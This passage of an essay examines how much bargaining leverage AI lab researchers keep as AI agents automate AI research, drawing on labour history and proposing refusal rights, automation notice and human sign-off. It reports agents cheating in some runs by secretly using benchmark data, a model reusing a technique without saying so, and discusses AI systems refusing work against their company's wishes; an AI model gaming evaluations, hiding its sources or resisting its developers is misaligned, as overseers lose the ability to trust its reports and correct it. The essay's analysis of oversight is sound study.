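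Together, these results put the labs nearer the second row of the table than the third. AI's ability to make researchers more productive has grown much faster than its ability to do research without them. A lab's unreleased models may be more advanced.

### The 2027 forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the labs to move down the table quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used a similar test for programmers, asking whether the leading company would rather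 fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding.

Neither test measures whether the company would be better off keeping both the AI and the staff. In the third row of the table, AI alone produces 300 and the staff without AI would produce 100, so a company forced to choose would keep the AI. Yet the staff still add 100 to what the AI can do, and their pay is the same as before AI. They could therefore keep some leverage after AI reaches the forecasters' threshold, though perhaps not for long, since Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

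Their methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. METR's study of Anthropic influenced them more than any other evidence. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4 per cent chance of so much acceleration by November. The forecast moved this far because of one report, so it could move back if METR revised its estimate.

### Carrying on through a strike

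Chicago's newspapers used typewritten pages to get through a 22-month strike, though no publisher wanted to use them permanently. AI agents could also help a lab get through a strike before they are good enough to replace its researchers. Customers could keep using the lab's existing models, and agents could keep improving whatever the lab knows how to measure. In a further test, Chen and colleagues ran twelve agents for a week on each of two larger models, and the agents reduced all ten faults together.

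A lab would have more trouble knowing whether to trust its agents' results. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, some by secretly using benchmark data. Owen and Bye had to check each result before they could tell that the reported gains were mostly due to chance. Managers could do some of the checking, much as the *Washington Post*'s managers ran its presses, but they would have to understand the research. A lab might put off difficult decisions during a strike of a few weeks, but over several months it would have to start relying on work that nobody had properly checked.

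Faster research also makes a strike more damaging to a lab while the agents still need people. If the lab is working at twice its old pace, a month-long strike loses two months' progress at the old rate, and its rivals would keep going. For now, this probably adds more to staff leverage than the agents' usefulness as strikebreakers takes away.

### What the staff can see

News International could prepare its Wapping plant in secret because its printers had no part in equipping it. AI researchers build and use the systems that might replace them, so a lab would struggle to hide its progress from all of them.

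People outside the lab know much less. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers, and nothing suggests that it wanted to keep them from its own staff. But a union organiser or a researcher at another lab has to rely on the published version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included, and that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate.

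Even well-informed staff may misjudge how soon AI could replace them. The London printers could have counted the presses, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Recording researchers' skill

General Electric's record-playback machines could repeat a machinist's work, but a machinist had to make the first example of each new part. Owen and Bye accidentally ran a similar test on AI models. Newer models came out before they had finished their study, and these had probably been trained on the paper describing the original technique. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of that technique without saying so, but it still did not match the original. In a separate test, Fable 5 could not solve the task even when given the paper's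 text.

AI models are less limited than a tape, however. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues began with published research and found new methods that worked on tests they had never seen, but they needed someone to decide beforehand how to measure a good method.

Numerical control moved skill from machinists to programmers. In AI research, skill seems to be moving to the people who choose the problems, design the tests and judge the results. These are often the same researchers who used to run the experiments, so the change does not yet take work away from them. But a lab may need far fewer people to judge experiments than it once needed to run them.

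The staff who remain could hold a choke point, because nobody else could safely act on the results that agents produce. The lab would therefore have good reason to keep this small group loyal. Pacific port employers wanted "steady men" to drive their cranes for the same reason, and a lab can offer its senior researchers much more than a port could offer a crane driver. The group would also have little outside support. The watchmen at Los Angeles and Long Beach had power because thousands of other dockworkers were expected to respect their picket line, whereas AI agents would keep working.

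### Selling a guarantee early

Pacific dockworkers agreed to give up their work rules for money in 1960, when employers still needed their consent. This comparison suggests that AI researchers would do better to negotiate now than to wait until a lab can manage without them.

DeepMind's founders negotiated early, but it didn't help them much. Lovely tells the story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. When the founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much, because Mark Zuckerberg would not agree to an independent ethics board. Google agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and to let an independent board govern any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. The board met once, in 2015, and the ban on military use lasted about a decade. The founders tried to break away in 2017 but stayed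 after Google raised their pay and that of their staff.

An early bargain is worth much less to staff if the employer decides whether it has been kept. Few researchers will have more leverage than DeepMind's founders had in 2014, and they got Google's promises written into the contract. But they seem to have had no practical way to enforce those promises once Google owned the company. Atlantic dockworkers, by comparison, have arbitrators who enforce their contract.

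### Where AI researchers differ from printers and moulders

No earlier group of workers designed its own replacement to the extent that AI researchers do. Researchers could slow automated AI research by refusing to work on it, whereas a compositor who boycotted computers would have had no effect on the company that made them. But building more capable AI is most of what a lab hires researchers to do, and one person's refusal would hardly delay it, so staff at several labs would have to refuse together. Lovely thinks staff can influence whether a company signs a Pentagon contract, but he doesn't expect them to stop it from pursuing its main goal of automating research.

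The employer's motive is different too. No public document from a lab resembles McCormick's March 1885 letter about its trouble with the moulders, and labs say openly that they want faster research. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had called GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he wanted. Any employer would also be interested in paying $4 an hour instead of $150, whether or not its staff had a union.

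Staff get very little protection from an employer's lack of hostile motive. Shipping companies adopted containers mainly to save money, but containers still eliminated most dock work. An employer can also find a new use for a machine during a dispute, as the gun contractor did with his neglected roller patent.

Rival labs protect staff more, because a researcher who leaves one lab can often do nearly the same work at another. The first lab then loses a researcher to a competitor. In the workshop example, this raises what the staff can earn elsewhere, which raises their pay. The protection may not last, because the rivals are automating too. If they all get similar agents at about the same time, their offers to researchers will all fall.

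Lab employees who leave also face losses that a machinist with a week's wages at stake did not. A LessWrong discussion, *what if ai safety employees unionised*, mentions unvested stock, which employees forfeit if they leave too soon. One contributor struggled to imagine many lab employees giving theirs up. Another noted that people who resign on principle lose all their bargaining power over the company.

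Staff demands often concern public safety, which an employer cannot settle with money. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies asked for more transparency and more freedom to criticise, The Spokesman-Review reported. In 2026, lab employees signed a letter supporting the ability to control the pace of AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer among the signers. Anthropic endorsed the letter, and its chief executive signed it.

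Because so many managers signed it, the letter was closer to joint lobbying than to pressure on an employer. The signers wanted the US government to lead the work, with other labs taking part. A lab can raise pay without waiting for its competitors, but if it slows down alone it may fall behind them. Staff who want slower development therefore need some influence over the whole industry, which a strike at one lab would not give them.

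Finally, an AI system might refuse to work, which a moulding machine could not do. Bayesian Investor's *Should You Honor an AI's Picket Line?* (2026) considers how much influence AI systems might gain over their companies as they become as important as human staff, and concludes that leverage will be harder for them to develop than for human staff. A company can retrain a system that refuses too often, so refusals the company does not want will last only if they come from a rule it cannot easily change. Forethought wants rules that make AI systems doing research refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get round security. Such rules would preserve a useful feature of human staff, the ability to refuse, but would not protect their jobs.

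### Refusal rights

Google DeepMind's British staff have asked for an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. A lab would give up little by granting this right, which would let people object to a project without resigning.

The right to refuse work is weak when one researcher uses it alone, because a manager can assign another researcher, and later perhaps an AI agent. It can stop a project only if many people use it and the lab cannot replace them, so it will become less effective as automation improves. An Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Unions for AI safety?*, also raises the danger that hiring teams will filter out people with a reputation for slowing the company down.

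Staff could gain something more lasting by bargaining over what the lab's research agents will refuse to do. For example, if researchers may decline to work on mass surveillance, they could ask the lab to train its agents to decline the same work. The engineers in Forethought's scenario want something like this. Managers would object, as they do in the scenario, that it makes the system less useful. They could also argue that a few hundred employees have no special authority to decide what an AI system used by millions should do. Limiting the rule to agents used inside the lab would partly answer the second objection.

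### Notice of automation

A notice clause would require a lab to tell staff before it handed a kind of work to AI, and to discuss the effects with them. Atlantic ports already have to complete a procedure with the union before they buy new equipment. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice have gone further in an open letter to management, calling for groups of non-managers to have a say in whether and how their parts of the company use AI, and in any resulting layoffs or hiring freezes.

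Labs could produce some of the necessary information fairly easily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out measures of how much of the company's research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. A contract could require a lab to keep reporting such figures even after they became embarrassing.

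A lab would probably reply that disclosing the details would help its competitors. For METR's study, Anthropic showed METR confidential evidence that it would not publish, and as a compromise, staff representatives could see the details on similar terms. The harder problem is deciding when notice is due. A port orders a crane and installs it on a known date, whereas a new model can change hundreds of jobs in a week, and staff may hand over their own tasks without any decision by management. The clause would have to depend on a threshold, such as the share of research that AI leads, and labs could dispute how to measure it. Notice would warn staff while they still had something to bargain with, but it would not let them stop the automation.

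### Human sign-off

Staff could also ask that a named person approve certain steps, such as starting a large training run or accepting the results of a safety test. This would protect their choke point by contract, and there is a good safety argument for it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that if AI did the research meant to keep later AI systems under control, the results could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI noticed, even if no system tried to sabotage the work. The company would then be wrongly confident that its next system was safe. The danger comes from research questions that have no clear score and are hard to supervise, where Epoch also found agents least reliable. Narayanan likewise thinks keeping people at enough points in the process is essential for staying in control.

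The same argument raises doubts about the remedy, because requiring people to sign off on work will not prevent errors if they cannot detect them. Reviewers would need enough time and access to check the work, and protection from dismissal if they refused to approve it. Managers might compare the rule to the one that made newspapers reset advertisements that had arrived ready to print, and the comparison would be fair if reviewers approved everything. A lab could test the reviewers by inserting known errors into the work and counting how many they caught.

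A more basic objection is that the reviewers might prefer speed. In another forum discussion, *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, a commenter replied that workers may care less about safety than management does. A contributor to *Unions for AI safety?* observed that workers often act on dangers to themselves but much less often on harm to the public, such as pollution. Safety-minded researchers may also gather at one company, which leaves fewer of them to influence the others. Many lab employees own shares that could gain value if their company stays ahead. The strongest show of leverage by any lab's employees came in 2023, when OpenAI's staff got their chief executive reinstated shortly before many of them expected to sell shares.

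The letters on safety show that many staff care about it, but they give up less by signing a letter than by delaying a product. A lab could give the final signature to outside evaluators who hold no shares in the company. That might make the check more reliable, but the evaluators would then control the choke point, and staff would have given up part of the leverage they were trying to keep.
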